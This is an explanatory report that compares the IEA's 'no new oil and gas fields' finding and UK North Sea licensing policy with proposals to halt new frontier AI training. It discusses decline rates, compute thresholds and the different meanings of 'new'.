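# Separating new frontier AI training from the use of existing AI: the precedent of "no new oil and gas fields"

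## What is being compared: oil fields and AI models, new and existing

In May 2021 the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation that advises on energy, published *Net Zero by 2050*, a roadmap to net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by that year. In the roadmap's pathway, the world needs no oil or gas fields beyond those already approved for development. Campaigners against fossil fuel expansion used this finding to draw a line between existing fields, which could keep producing until they ran down, and new ones, which companies should not start.

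Some people propose a similar boundary for artificial intelligence (AI). They would halt the training of new frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, and leave everyone free to use the models that already exist. The comparison raises three questions:

1. What made the oil line credible?
2. Can computing power, or a tested level of capability, mark an equivalent line for AI?
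3. Do today's AI applications need continued frontier training to keep their value?

How much society would lose from a halt depends largely on the last of these questions. If a coding assistant or a translation tool stays about as useful without a successor, society could keep most of what AI now offers and forgo only future gains. If such tools need steady replacement, a halt to training would also gradually end their use. But none of the questions can be answered clearly without first defining "new", and that depends on how a field or a model comes into being.

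### The life of an oil or gas field

Norway is a convenient example because a single law, the Petroleum Act, regulates every phase of a field's life. According to Norsk Petroleum's official guide, *The Petroleum Act and the licensing system*, the Norwegian parliament must first open an area of seabed to the industry, after the energy ministry has assessed the likely economic, social and environmental effects. The government then awards a group of companies a production licence, which gives them exclusive rights to explore, drill and produce in the area it covers. Despite its name, the licence reserves an initial period of up to ten years for exploration, and many licences never lead to production.

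If the companies find something worth developing, they submit a plan for development and operation, including a second impact assessment. The ministry must approve the plan before they go ahead, and the largest projects go before parliament first. The licence then continues, in most cases for 30 years. Between two and five years before it expires, or before an installation closes for good, the companies must submit a plan for shutting down and for removing the installation or making it safe.

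*The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates* (IEA, 2025) puts the average time from exploration licence to first production at almost 20 years for recent conventional projects: five years to discover the field, eight to appraise and approve it, and six to build the necessary infrastructure.

Production also follows a typical pattern. Planète Énergies' *The Life Cycle of Oil and Gas Fields* divides it into a start-up of two or three years, while output climbs as companies drill more wells; a plateau of about the same length, or longer in large fields; and a decline of 1% to 10% a year. The percentage by which an existing field's output falls each year is its decline rate. One version of this rate describes fields in which companies keep investing, for example by drilling extra wells between the old ones or pumping in water to push out more oil. The other, the natural decline rate,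 is higher and describes what would happen if all such investment stopped. A rule against new fields still lets companies invest in old ones, so the lower rate normally applies.

The IEA counted a field as new if nobody had approved it for development by the cut-off date, which in the 2021 roadmap was that same year. A field that a company had discovered, mapped and spent years appraising was therefore still new if it lacked approval, while a field approved just before the cut-off counted as existing even if it was only a plan. Lawyers call this kind of exemption grandfathering, which means that what existed before a rule continues under the old terms. A field approved in 2021 would take six years to build and start producing around 2027, and fields commonly produce for 15 or 20 years, according to *Zeroing In*, a guide for investors from the International Institute for Sustainable Development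 (IISD). The exemption therefore allows production well into the 2040s.

Even with oil and gas fields, separating new from existing takes some judgement. By the IEA's count, around two-thirds of the conventional projects approved in recent years were expansions of existing fields.

### The life of an AI model

Each AI model discussed here is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a recipe for using them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A training run is the computation that produces or changes those numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in order.

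Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples and adjust its parameters when it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes the base model for use. It can include further training on chosen examples, such as a large collection of medical images, and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. The reward can come from human judges or, for tasks such as mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is correct. Post-training has usually needed far less computation but far more human labour than pre-training.

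Next the developers build the model into a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters, web access and other software. A company can deploy the system externally, to customers, or internally, for its own staff and research. The two main ways to release a model are to publish its parameters for anyone to download (an open-weight model) or to keep them on the developer's own servers and sell access.

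Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. It needs chips and electricity for as long as anyone uses the model, but it does not change the model's parameters, so a model has no natural decline rate in the oil engineer's sense. Its information does become outdated. Developers address this partly with small rounds of further training and partly by connecting the model to up-to-date databases, neither of which requires repeating pre-training.

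The last stage is retirement, when a company stops offering a model and usually moves its customers to a newer one. For a model on the company's own servers, this is a business decision, and the company can make it while the model still works well. Nobody can retire an open-weight model in the same way, because other people hold copies.

AI has no long-established point at which a model counts as "new", comparable to the ministry's approval of an oil field's development plan. The European Commission had to define one to apply the EU's AI Act. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the Commission considers a model's life to begin at the start of the large pre-training run and to include whatever the same company does to the model afterwards. Under this definition, a company could extend an old model for years without ever producing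 a new one, much as an oil company drills outward from an old field. An exemption for projects already begun would also cover far less future work in AI than in oil, because a pre-training run under way on the cut-off date would finish within months, while oil projects involve years of construction.

### How to measure a training run

Limiting training by size requires a unit of size. The usual one is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Engineers also rate chips in FLOP per second, a measure of speed that is easily confused with the total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP per second to the car's speed.

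The calculation is then chips times speed times time. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's own scientific service, gives round figures for a large run: a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of about 10¹⁵ (a thousand million million) FLOP per second, running for two to four months. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7,800,000 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

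Training typically runs at 20% to 60% of a cluster's top speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. At 40%, the run uses about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

*Thomson* (2026), a paper by the developers of the language model Thomson-1.0-Large, applies this formula to that model's training, which used about 88,000 chip-hours. The chips would have performed 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP at full speed, but at the speed they reached, they performed 4.6 × 10²³. The imaginary run above is nearly 700 times larger.

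Training computation can also be estimated without knowing which chips were used, by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. The factor is six because, for each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Inference needs only the first two, so a model has used as much computation in service as in training once it has processed about three times as many tokens as were in its training data. A single request uses almost no computation compared with a training run, but a model with hundreds of millions of users can pass that point, sometimes many times over.

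These sums matter because developers can do them before a training run begins. They therefore know in advance whether they are covered by a compute threshold, a number of training FLOP above which a rule applies. Such thresholds have two weaknesses. First, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that there is no agreed standard for what to include, and that most estimates count only the final pre-training run, while the EU's AI Act also counts later training and the computation used to make artificial training data. Second, algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data, allows a fixed number of FLOP to produce a more capable model each year.

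The alternative is a capability threshold, a level of tested ability above which a rule applies, such as being able to give real help with a weapon or to carry out AI research without people. This targets the abilities people worry about, but the developer has to at least partly train a model before testing whether it exceeds the threshold.

### Three meanings of "no new frontier AI"

A government that refuses to approve an oil field prevents its construction, the production of oil from it and the sale of that oil all at once. No single act does as much in AI, and people who call for "no new frontier AI" may have quite different prohibitions in mind.

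They may mean no larger training runs, a limit that a compute threshold expresses directly. Developers could still train any model below the threshold and improve the models they already had. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas they used to come mostly from bigger models and more pre-training. A model that works through a problem in many intermediate steps can solve problems that it cannot solve when it answers at once. A company that obeyed a cap on training runs might therefore still produce systems much more capable than today's.

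They may mean no models more capable than existing ones. This limits capability however it is achieved, so it closes the gap just described. It also permits a very large training run that only replaces an ageing model with one that is equally capable but has more recent knowledge, which a cap on computation might forbid. But it is hard to define what must not improve. Developers often surround a model with software that lets it plan, use tools and check its own work, and this can let an old model do new things without any change to its parameters. Anyone drafting a ban on more capable models would have to decide whether that counts.

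Or they may mean no new releases. A company could then keep training models and using them internally, including to build the next model. Outsiders already know little about the systems that AI companies run internally, and a ban on releases would widen the gap between what those companies have and what everyone else has. It would also hurt ordinary users, because companies retire models. With no new releases to replace them, fewer models would be available after each retirement, unless the rule also required companies to keep old models running.

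Which of these a halt should mean depends on its purpose, and the comparison with oil is weakest on this point. The IEA derived "no new fields" from an energy model with a fixed goal. Its Net Zero Emissions scenario (NZE) starts from net-zero energy emissions in 2050, a target chosen to give an even chance of limiting global warming to 1.5°C, and works backwards to what must happen before then. In the scenario, demand for oil and gas falls steeply enough that existing and already approved fields can supply what is still needed. When the roadmap came out, countries responsible for about 70% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions had already pledged to reach net zero. A government could still reject the goal or doubt that demand would fall so fast, but it could see which assumption it was rejecting.

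No agreed goal of that kind exists for AI. Governments have not settled on what quantity to limit, at what level, or by what date, so modellers have no target to work backwards from. People who want a halt also have different reasons for wanting it. A ban on releases might satisfy someone who fears for jobs, but it would do very little for someone who fears that a company will lose control of a model it has never released.

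## Energy scenarios: how the IEA concluded that no new fields are needed

The IEA's modellers worked back from the 2050 goal, first settling what people, companies and governments would have to change along the way. Most of the calculation concerned these changes rather than oil fields. The resulting 2021 roadmap has more than 400 milestones, according to its press release, the IEA's *Pathway to critical and formidable goal of net zero emissions by 2050*. For example, sales of new cars with internal combustion engines end by 2035, and the world's electricity supply reaches net-zero emissions by 2040.

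Many of these milestones reduce demand for fossil fuels. An electric car needs no petrol, for example, and a house with a heat pump needs no gas boiler. Together, the changes cut oil demand by about 75% and gas demand by about 55% between 2020 and 2050. In the 2023 version of the scenario, about 70% of the oil still used in 2050 goes into products such as asphalt, lubricants and chemicals instead of being burned as fuel.

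The modellers settled demand before they turned to supply. They estimated how much the fields already in production would yield as they aged, added the expected output of fields that companies had approved but not finished building, and found that the total was enough to meet demand.

The roadmap's key sentence is that, apart from projects to which companies had committed by 2021, "there are no new oil and gas fields approved for development in our ...". It is easy to overlook the words "in our pathway", which limit the finding to a scenario where oil demand falls by three quarters. The IEA made no such finding for a world in which demand stays high. The press release was blunter, listing "from today, no investment in new fossil fuel supply projects" among the milestones. Read alone, that looks like an instruction to oil companies regardless of demand.

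### The subtraction

The comparison comes down to one line:

new supply needed = demand − output of existing and approved fields

If the answer is zero or less, the world needs no new fields.

Suppose the world uses 100 units of oil this year and existing fields produce exactly that. If demand falls by 4% a year, it will be about 66 units after ten years (100 × 0.96¹⁰). The IEA estimates that global output would fall by 8% a year if companies stopped all investment in production. Output would then be about 43 units after ten years (100 × 0.92¹⁰), which is 23 units short of demand.

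The IEA's finding is consistent with this, because it allows companies to keep spending on the fields they already have. Where companies have kept investing in conventional oil fields that are past their peak, output has fallen by an average of 5.6% a year. At that rate the fields would still produce about 56 units after ten years, and the shortage would be about 10. Approved projects that have yet to start, and young fields whose output is still rising, can make up that shortage.

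The IEA's 2025 report on decline rates gives figures for 2035, with oil in million barrels a day (mb/d) and gas in billion cubic metres a year (bcm).

| In 2035 | Oil (mb/d) | Gas (bcm) |
|---|---|---|
| Output if all investment stops at the end of 2025 | 42 | 1,600 |
| Added by investment in conventional fields past their peak | 10 | 500 |
| Added by existing fields that have not yet peaked | 5 | 70 |
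| Added by approved conventional projects not yet producing | 7 | 410 |
| Total | 64 | 2,600 |
| Demand in the NZE | 55 | 2,250 |
| New supply needed | none (9 to spare) | none (350 to spare) |

Without any investment, the world would be 13 mb/d short of oil even though demand had almost halved. With investment in existing and approved fields, it would have 9 mb/d to spare. That surplus doesn't count further drilling for "unconventional" oil, which companies extract from shale by fracturing the rock or from oil sands by mining and steam. With continued investment in these sources too, output would be 82 mb/d.

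These figures also show that demand could fall more slowly than in the scenario without requiring new fields. Global oil supply was 100 mb/d in 2024, so it would have to fall by about 5.3% a year to reach the scenario's 55 mb/d by 2035. The 64 mb/d from existing and approved conventional projects would be enough if demand fell by at least about 4% a year. With continued investment in shale and oil sands, supply would be enough if demand fell by at least a little under 2% a year.

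Demand has so far risen, by close to 1 mb/d a year between 2000 and 2024, whereas in the scenario it falls by about 4 mb/d a year. The IEA calculates that keeping supply at its current level until 2050 would require 47 mb/d of oil, almost half of today's total, from projects that have not yet been approved, even with continued investment in existing fields.

The oil line was credible in large part because the subtraction was simple. Demand and output are both measured in barrels a day, and forecasters publish estimates of each. AI has no such unit for comparing what society needs with what existing models can supply.

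### How fast existing fields run down

The IEA can forecast output from existing fields more confidently than demand because it has decades of production records. For the 2025 report, it used data from Rystad Energy, a consulting and data firm, on about 15,000 fields whose output had peaked. An algorithm identified each field's peak and the dates when output had dropped to 85% and then 50% of that peak, and analysts reviewed the results for the largest fields.

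Conventional gas fields decline faster than oil fields, by an average of 6.8% a year compared with 5.6%. The rates vary widely with field size and location. The largest oil fields, called supergiants, decline by 2.7% a year, and small ones by more than 11.6%. Oil fields in the Middle East decline by 1.8% a year, and those in Europe, many of them offshore, by 9.7%.

The estimate of decline without investment is less certain, because companies almost never stop spending on a working field altogether, so there is no record of what would happen if they did. The IEA had to infer it region by region. It used typical development costs to estimate how much extra oil and gas companies had produced by spending on existing fields, then subtracted that amount from actual production. The resulting decline rates were about three percentage points steeper than the recorded rates.

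Those rates have been rising. The IEA estimates that stopping all investment in 2010 would have cut world oil production by 3.9 mb/d each year, and that stopping it now would cut production by 5.5 mb/d each year, more than Brazil and Norway produce together. One reason is that the world produces more oil than it did in 2010. Another is the fast decline of shale wells, which yield about 80% of their lifetime output in their first two years, compared with less than 10% for conventional wells. More than three quarters of the wells that American companies started up in 2025 only replace output lost from older wells.

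Since 2019, companies have therefore spent about 90% of their investment in oil and gas production on offsetting decline, an average of about $500 billion out of $550 billion a year. They can replace lost output by getting more from existing fields or by opening new ones, and a rule against new fields would stop only the latter. Developing a new field costs 50% to 150% more, on average, than maintaining or developing an existing one.

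### Why demand has to fall first

In its *Net Zero Roadmap* (2023), which updated the 2021 scenario, the IEA wrote that a surge in clean energy investment "is what removes the need for new fossil fuel ...". In the updated scenario, this investment grows from $1.8 trillion in 2023 to about $4.5 trillion a year in the early 2030s. The IEA warned that if companies cut spending on oil and gas before clean energy had expanded and demand had begun to fall, prices would stay high for a long time, making an orderly transition less likely.

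The finding supports a halt to new fields as part of a larger plan, and the rest of that plan is harder. In the 2021 version, nearly half of the emission cuts in 2050 came from technologies not yet on the market. By 2023 the share had dropped to about 35%, partly because some of those technologies had reached the market. Governments' policies were far behind the plan, and the IEA estimated in 2023 that they would lead to 2.4°C of warming by 2100.

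Approving too many fields also has drawbacks. Companies kept approving them after the 2021 roadmap appeared, and the IEA expected these projects to add about 4 mb/d of oil and 170 bcm of gas in 2030, mainly in the Middle East and South America. Because the projects had already been approved, the IEA changed its scenario to include them. It moved the cut-off from 2021 to 2023, which turned some "new" fields into existing ones, and some production now had to end before its fields were exhausted.

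Any distinction between new and existing projects that depends on a date has a weakness, which is that the date can move. Each time the IEA updates its scenario, the fields that companies have approved since the last update are added to those it permits. A rule that exempted all AI models trained before a cut-off date would have the same weakness if governments kept postponing the date.

The 2023 update also softened the wording slightly, from "no new oil and natural gas fields" to no new "long-lead-time" projects (S&P Global, 2023). The qualification matters mostly for shale. A shale well can produce its first oil as little as three months after a company approves it, so drilling can respond to a temporary shortage and then stop, whereas a large offshore field commits its owners for decades. The updated scenario includes some shale drilling to prevent a sudden drop in supply, along with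 extra wells in existing conventional fields.

Shale wells are hard to classify as new or existing developments. Each well drains only a small volume of rock, so it could count as a new development. But companies drill the wells close together and often share equipment between them, so each well could also count as a small extension of an existing project. The IEA recognised both views and counted shale separately from conventional oil when adding up future supply.

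A slide from a presentation of the IEA's *The Oil and Gas Industry in Net Zero Transitions* (2023) includes the sentence "Investment in oil and gas is required in all scenarios", followed immediately by the point that nobody approves new projects in the NZE. The two statements are consistent because the investment required in the NZE goes into existing and already approved projects.

### What the 2025 report kept and what it qualified

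The 2025 decline-rate report opens by complaining that discussions of the future of oil and gas pay too much attention to demand and too little to supply. It includes the comparison in the table above and repeats the 2021 roadmap's conclusion that if demand falls as fast as it does in the NZE, the world as a whole needs no new conventional projects with long lead times. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The International Energy Agency Acknowledges the Need for More Oil and Gas* nevertheless called the report "a significant departure" from the roadmap.

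*IEA reiterates 'no new oil and gas needed'* (Evans, 2025), from the climate news site Carbon Brief, explained that the change was in emphasis. Many newspapers had reported the 2021 finding as a demand that oil and gas development stop. The 2025 report made it much clearer that demand has to fall first, and that the world will need new fields if it doesn't. The industry was not preparing for such a fall, since investment was heading for $570 billion in 2025, enough for modest growth in production.

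The report also estimated that in 2050, about 8 mb/d of oil production and 250 bcm of gas production would have to shut down sooner than the fields' normal decline would require. These would be the most expensive projects, and their owners could lose part of their investment. A company that opens a new field expecting demand to stay high therefore risks having no buyers for its output if the world gets onto the 1.5°C path.

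A calculation for the whole world also doesn't show which countries produce the oil. Output declines most slowly in the giant onshore fields of the Middle East and Russia, so if all investment stopped, the share of the world's oil coming from Russia and the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, would rise from 43% to 53% by 2035 and to more than 65% by 2050. The NZE includes continued investment, which softens this effect, but supply still becomes more concentrated as demand shrinks and high-cost producers drop out. A government can therefore accept that the world needs no new fields and still want to develop one, to avoid depending on other countries for oil.

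### Whether other scenarios give the same answer

The IEA calls the NZE scenario a pathway to net zero, "but not the only one". The IISD argues that different assumptions would still leave no room for new fields, because the conclusion follows from the arithmetic of limiting warming to 1.5°C and does not depend on the IEA's modelling choices.

Green, Bois von Kursk and Pye (2024) tested this in *No new fossil fuel projects*, published in *Science*. They took the scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, had collected for its latest assessment, and kept those that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. They excluded scenarios that relied on storing more carbon than the IPCC considered feasible and sustainable. Using Rystad's output forecasts, they found that fields already producing or under development could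 meet the demand for oil and gas in the 26 scenarios in the published comparison.

They also went beyond the IEA by applying the same test to power stations, using data from Global Energy Monitor, which tracks energy projects. The world already has far more coal-fired capacity than the scenarios allow. Existing gas-fired stations and those under construction are enough in most scenarios. The exceptions are in India and Sub-Saharan Africa, where modelled demand for gas power slightly exceeds capacity.

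Green and colleagues do not think these exceptions justify new gas plants. They argue that renewables have since become so cheap that gas can hardly compete in India, and that African governments have good reason to avoid plants that may soon lose their value. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on later market conditions that the scenarios did not include. The team left coal mining out of the comparison for lack of adequate data, though coal production in the scenarios falls by more than 90% by 2040.

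The test checks the demand side of the IEA's subtraction well but the supply side less well, because both teams took their field data from Rystad and any error in that database would affect both. The authors also advocate a worldwide norm against new fossil fuel projects, and two of them disclose that they gave expert testimony for an environmental group in a lawsuit against a fossil fuel company.

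Green and colleagues' choice of scenarios matters more. If people can later take large amounts of carbon dioxide out of the air, they can burn more oil and gas now and still meet the target. Green and colleagues excluded the scenarios that rely most on carbon removal, which are among those most likely to leave room for new fields. They had a good reason, because nobody has shown that carbon removal works on such a scale, and if it failed, the target would be out of reach. Still, how much to rely on an unproven technology is a judgement about risk, and the IISD's claim about arithmetic holds once somebody has made that judgement.

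### The carbon in existing fields

The IEA and Green and colleagues both asked whether existing fields can produce enough each year. In *Existing Fossil Fuel Extraction Would Warm the World beyond 1.5 °C*, Trout, Muttitt and colleagues (2022) instead asked how much carbon dioxide would result if companies extracted everything in the oil fields, gas fields and coal mines they had already developed or were building. They compared the total with the carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit without exceeding a given level of warming.

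Nearly 40% of the fossil fuel in developed fields and mines would have to stay in the ground for a 50-50 chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C, according to Common Dreams' *Study Finds Many Existing Oil and Gas Sites Must Be Shut Down* (2022). Holst's *Existing oil, gas, and coal extraction sites need to be closed down* (2022), written for the journal's publisher, explains that this figure assumes no large-scale carbon capture or removal. Oil Change International, the campaign group where Trout worked, later raised the estimate to 60%. Such estimates tend to rise because every year of emissions uses up part of the carbon budget.

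One group of researchers found that existing fields hold just about enough oil, and another found that they hold far too much fossil fuel. A second invented example shows how both can be right. Suppose again that the world uses and produces 100 units a year, but now output from existing fields falls by 4% a year and demand by 6%. Output is never below demand, so the world needs no new fields. But over all future years the fields can produce 2,500 units (100 ÷ 0.04) and the world will use only about 1,670 (100 ÷ 0.06), so a third of the oil has to stay in the ground.

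The surplus that makes new fields unnecessary also means that some existing ones must close early. The IEA's 8 mb/d of early closures in 2050 is much milder than the figure from Trout and colleagues, partly because their figure includes coal, which releases more carbon dioxide than oil or gas for the same energy, and partly because the IEA's scenario includes some carbon capture and removal. In the 2023 version, a third of the fossil fuels still used in 2050 go to plants that capture their carbon.

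A halt to new fields could therefore be, as Muttitt put it in The Guardian, "a necessary step, but still not enough". Muttitt added that governments would have to revoke some existing licences. If existing AI models already carried more risk than society was willing to accept, even a strictly enforced halt to training would also be inadequate.

The carbon budget limits the total amount of fuel that people burn, whichever fields it comes from, so halting new fields is not strictly necessary. Green and colleagues acknowledge that the world could in theory open new fields and stay within the budget by closing more of the old ones, but they reject this for practical reasons. Once a company has paid to build a field, it will want to keep producing for as long as the price covers its running costs, even if it never recovers the construction costs. Companies also lobby harder to protect such investments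 than to defend planned projects, and unions fight harder for jobs their members already have.

Existing fields also have more legal protection than new ones. Under many trade and investment treaties, a foreign company can take a government to a private tribunal over new rules that reduce the profits of a project the company has already built, but not over a refusal to approve a new project.

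## The policy record: how "no new fields" became a rule and where it blurred

Green and colleagues argue that campaigners should concentrate on stopping new projects instead of closing old ones, partly because existing fields have legal protection, sunk capital and companies lobbying for them. A planned field has fewer defenders, since it employs hardly anyone and its backers can still invest elsewhere. Local people often oppose a proposed project but tolerate it once it is running, especially if it brings money to the area. Legislators respond to these pressures, so they find it easier to impose strict rules on newcomers than on companies already in the market.

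### The proposed norm

Green and colleagues want a "No New Fossil" norm, a shared standard that governments would be ashamed to break. Their historical models are the campaigns against the slave trade and nuclear testing. Both practices were profitable or strategically useful, but committed groups publicised the harm, won over influential people and pressed governments into bans. Green and colleagues concede that the parallel is imperfect.

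They think "no new projects" suits such a campaign better than "phase out fossil fuels", partly because norms spread most easily as simple demands to stop doing something. A proposed field also gives people a common target, since those worried about the climate, their health or the local environment can all oppose the same permit.

The other advantages concern trust between governments. A leader who promises net zero by 2050 will be out of office by then, but one who promises to stop issuing permits can be caught breaking that promise within months. Outsiders can check, because governments grant permits through public procedures and nobody can build an oil platform in secret. Governments that have stopped approving projects can therefore verify that others have too, and may then be willing to agree to something more ambitious.

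Ideally, each country would write the norm into law, so that it also applied to the next government. Internationally, it would start with clubs of willing states, such as the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance, whose members have agreed to issue no new exploration or production licences. It might end in a treaty with financial help for poorer countries. Green and colleagues argue that clubs can attract large economies, citing Germany and the United States, which joined a similar alliance against new coal power stations. The American example is weaker now, because the administration that took office in January 2025 set out to expand fossil fuel production.

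Green and colleagues count expansions of existing projects as new, but they do not say where maintenance ends and expansion begins. The distinction matters because the IEA's finding depends on continued investment in existing fields. If every extra well counted as an expansion, a ban on new projects would come close to stopping all investment, and even the NZE's much-reduced demand for oil would exceed supply in 2035.

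### How campaigners used the finding

On 18 May 2021, the day the IEA's roadmap came out, the campaign group Oil Change International declared that the industry had "lost a powerful shield". Common Dreams reprinted its response as *The IEA--the World's Most Influential Energy Modelling Agency--Closes the Door*. For years, companies and governments had used the IEA's scenarios to defend projects such as a Canadian oil sands pipeline, Arctic drilling and an Australian coal mine. Those scenarios assumed much more warming than 1.5°C and so left plenty of room for new supply.

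The group had been making a similar case since 2016, when it calculated that fields and mines already operating or under construction held enough fuel to take the world well past 1.5°C. In 2021 the IEA made the case too. Oil-importing countries had founded the agency in 1974, after an Arab oil embargo, to protect their supplies, and its members must still hold emergency stocks equal to 90 days of net imports. Unlike an environmental group, the IEA had no obvious motive to conclude that the world needed no new oil fields, and governments and investors were already using its forecasts to plan.

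Oil Change International accepted the conclusion but rejected several of the assumptions behind it. In the IEA's model, annual carbon capture and storage grows from 0.04 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to 1.6 billion by 2030, which the group called wildly optimistic. It also thought the model used too much gas and bioenergy and too little solar power. The objection to carbon capture strengthens the conclusion, because a model with less of it would have to burn less fossil fuel to stay within the same carbon budget, and so would have even less need of new fields. Cutting bioenergy could increase that need, because something has to replace it, and the group was relying on wind and solar power to grow faster than the IEA expected.

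The finding was soon restated without its condition. The group's response quoted the full sentence, including the words "in our pathway", but ended with a remark by the IEA's head, Fatih Birol: "The world does not need any new investments in oil, coal or gas." Taken literally, this contradicts the roadmap, which requires continued investment in existing fields.

### Britain's ban on new licences

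The British government had helped to commission the roadmap. Birol criticised the government on the day of publication for still supporting new oil and gas, but it continued licensing. Its 33rd licensing round drew 115 applications from 76 companies, and the regulator announced the first awards on 30 October 2023, according to the campaign group Stop Cambo (2023).

Labour, then in opposition, promised to issue no new licences, and it won the election of July 2024. The scope of that promise depends on the difference between a licence and a development consent, which a minister explained to the House of Lords in February 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Rosebank and Jackdaw Oilfields*, 2025). As in Norway, a licence allows a company to search and drill, but developing a field requires separate consent, which often comes about five years later and sometimes much later. Rosebank, a large oil field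 west of Shetland, was licensed in the early 2000s and got its first development approval in September 2023.

A ban on new licences therefore does not cover fields that are already licensed but not yet developed. *Paving the way to net zero* (2024), a policy brief from Oxford University's Smith School, warned the new government that it would have to deal with the emissions from these fields. During the public consultation that followed, some respondents asked the government to refuse consent for new projects in licensed areas as well.

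The UK government's *North Sea Future Plan*, published in November 2025, committed to issuing no new licences to explore new fields and to keeping existing fields open for their whole lifetime. The regulator, the North Sea Transition Authority (NSTA), can still extend old licences or let one company transfer them to another. The plan also admitted that new licences would have made only a marginal difference to future production. The ban therefore gave up little production, and it mainly served as what the government called a clear signal of commitment to the 1.5°C goal.

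The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *North Sea Future Plan for fair, managed and prosperous transition* (2025) justified the ban by citing scientific evidence that exploring for new fossil fuels is incompatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C. The IEA's stricter rule was against approving new fields for development, so it excluded even a field licensed twenty years earlier but never developed. Britain used a similar justification for a rule that stopped projects only at the much earlier licensing stage.

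### Tie-backs

The second British commitment added another category. As old fields close, the remaining ones bear more of the cost of shared pipelines and platforms, so some close early. Output from a tie-back, a well or small field connected by pipeline to an existing platform, can help keep that platform running. The plan therefore introduced Transitional Energy Certificates. These would give companies rights over unlicensed seabed if they needed no exploration there, if the site was part of an existing field or was next to one and linked to it by a tie-back, and if the activity was necessary for an orderly transition.

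Such a site can hold oil or gas that nobody has produced. A geologist may consider it a separate field, and the IEA would count it as another project without approval, but British policy treats it as part of managing an existing field.

Five months after the plan, the UK government's *Criteria for Transitional Energy Certificates* (2026) moved the boundary by widening "adjacent" to "adjacent or in close proximity", without giving a distance. In October 2026 the government, under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked regulators to fast-track urgent tie-backs before Parliament had passed the law creating the certificates, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Government plans to fast-track new North Sea tiebacks before legislation passed* (2026).

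Before the plan appeared, many people had expected the government to use tie-backs to weaken the ban. Platform, a campaign group that had pressed for the ban, judged the result tolerable in *How We Won, How We Build On It*. Denmark's equivalent exception allows exploration in neighbouring blocks as well as production, while the British one rules exploration out. Platform also cited an analysis by another group, Uplift, that found tie-backs had little potential for viable new production.

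Official figures suggest that far more oil depends on whether old licences count than on the exemption for tie-backs, although the exemption attracted the argument. The certificates could unlock about 60 million barrels of oil, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Energy reforms to cut bills and put power back in people's hands* (2026). An overview by the NSTA (2026) lists 14 projects on their way to a consent decision, with 800 million barrels between them, more than 13 times as much.

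The ban is still only a policy. On 4 November 2026, the government introduced the Energy Independence Bill, which would put both the ban and the certificates into law. UK Parliament's *Energy Independence Bill* (2026) lists first reading, the formal introduction, as the only stage completed.

### Rosebank and Jackdaw in court

Rosebank and Jackdaw, a gas field east of Aberdeen, show how long a project can be neither clearly new nor clearly existing. The licensing pledge did not cover either field because both had been licensed for many years, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK's New Prime Minister Faces Early Test on Offshore Oil and Gas*. Environmental groups went to court over the later consent to develop them.

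| | Jackdaw (gas) | Rosebank (oil) |
|---|---|---|
| First approval | June 2022 | September 2023 |
| Court overturns approval | January 2025 | January 2025 |
| Second decision | Approved 21 October 2026 | Postponed to 2027 |
| Expected output | About 6% of UK gas production at peak | About 70,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day |

*Jackdaw and Rosebank* (Hamid, 2026) gives the dates of the first approvals from the perspective of Greenpeace, one of the claimants. The claimants argued that the companies' environmental assessments had covered the emissions from extracting the oil and gas but not the much larger emissions from burning it (Scope 3 emissions). They did not argue that the world needs no new fields.

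In June 2024 the Supreme Court had ruled in a case about oil wells in Surrey that such emissions are an inevitable consequence of extraction, so an assessment has to include them. The Court of Session in Edinburgh applied the same reasoning to the two North Sea fields and overturned both approvals. It allowed construction to continue but barred production until the government had decided again. According to Enerdata's *The UK sets tougher guidance for North Sea extraction projects*, the government then issued guidance that for the first time required North Sea operators to assess these emissions.

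The judgment changed what the government had to consider, but a minister can still approve a field after reading how much warming it will cause. Both companies' applications went back through assessment and public consultation. *Adura submits new details to regulator for Jackdaw and Rosebank* (Swagath, 2026) reports that investors had spent more than £3 billion on the two projects by June 2026. In September, with the decision still open, the industry news site energy-pedia (2026) described Jackdaw as 99% complete.

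The energy secretary, Miatta Fahnbulleh, cleared Jackdaw, itself a tie-back, the following month. EconoTimes' *UK Approves Jackdaw Gas Output, Leaves Rosebank Consent Unresolved* (2026) reported that it might begin supplying gas within days and last up to 11 years. In mid-November, Ithaca Energy, which owns 20% of Rosebank, told investors it still expected approval for the field by the end of the year, according to MarineLink's *British Government Approval for Rosebank Oilfield Expected by End of Year* (2026). In early December, Grenada Chronicle's *Why is the UK delaying a decision on Rosebank oil until 2027?* (2026) reported that Fahnbulleh would wait until the new year to decide. Labour MPs are split over Rosebank, and Burnham has promised a decision "soon", according to Politics Home's *Government Taking 'Extra Time' To Get Rosebank Decision Right, Says PM* (2026).

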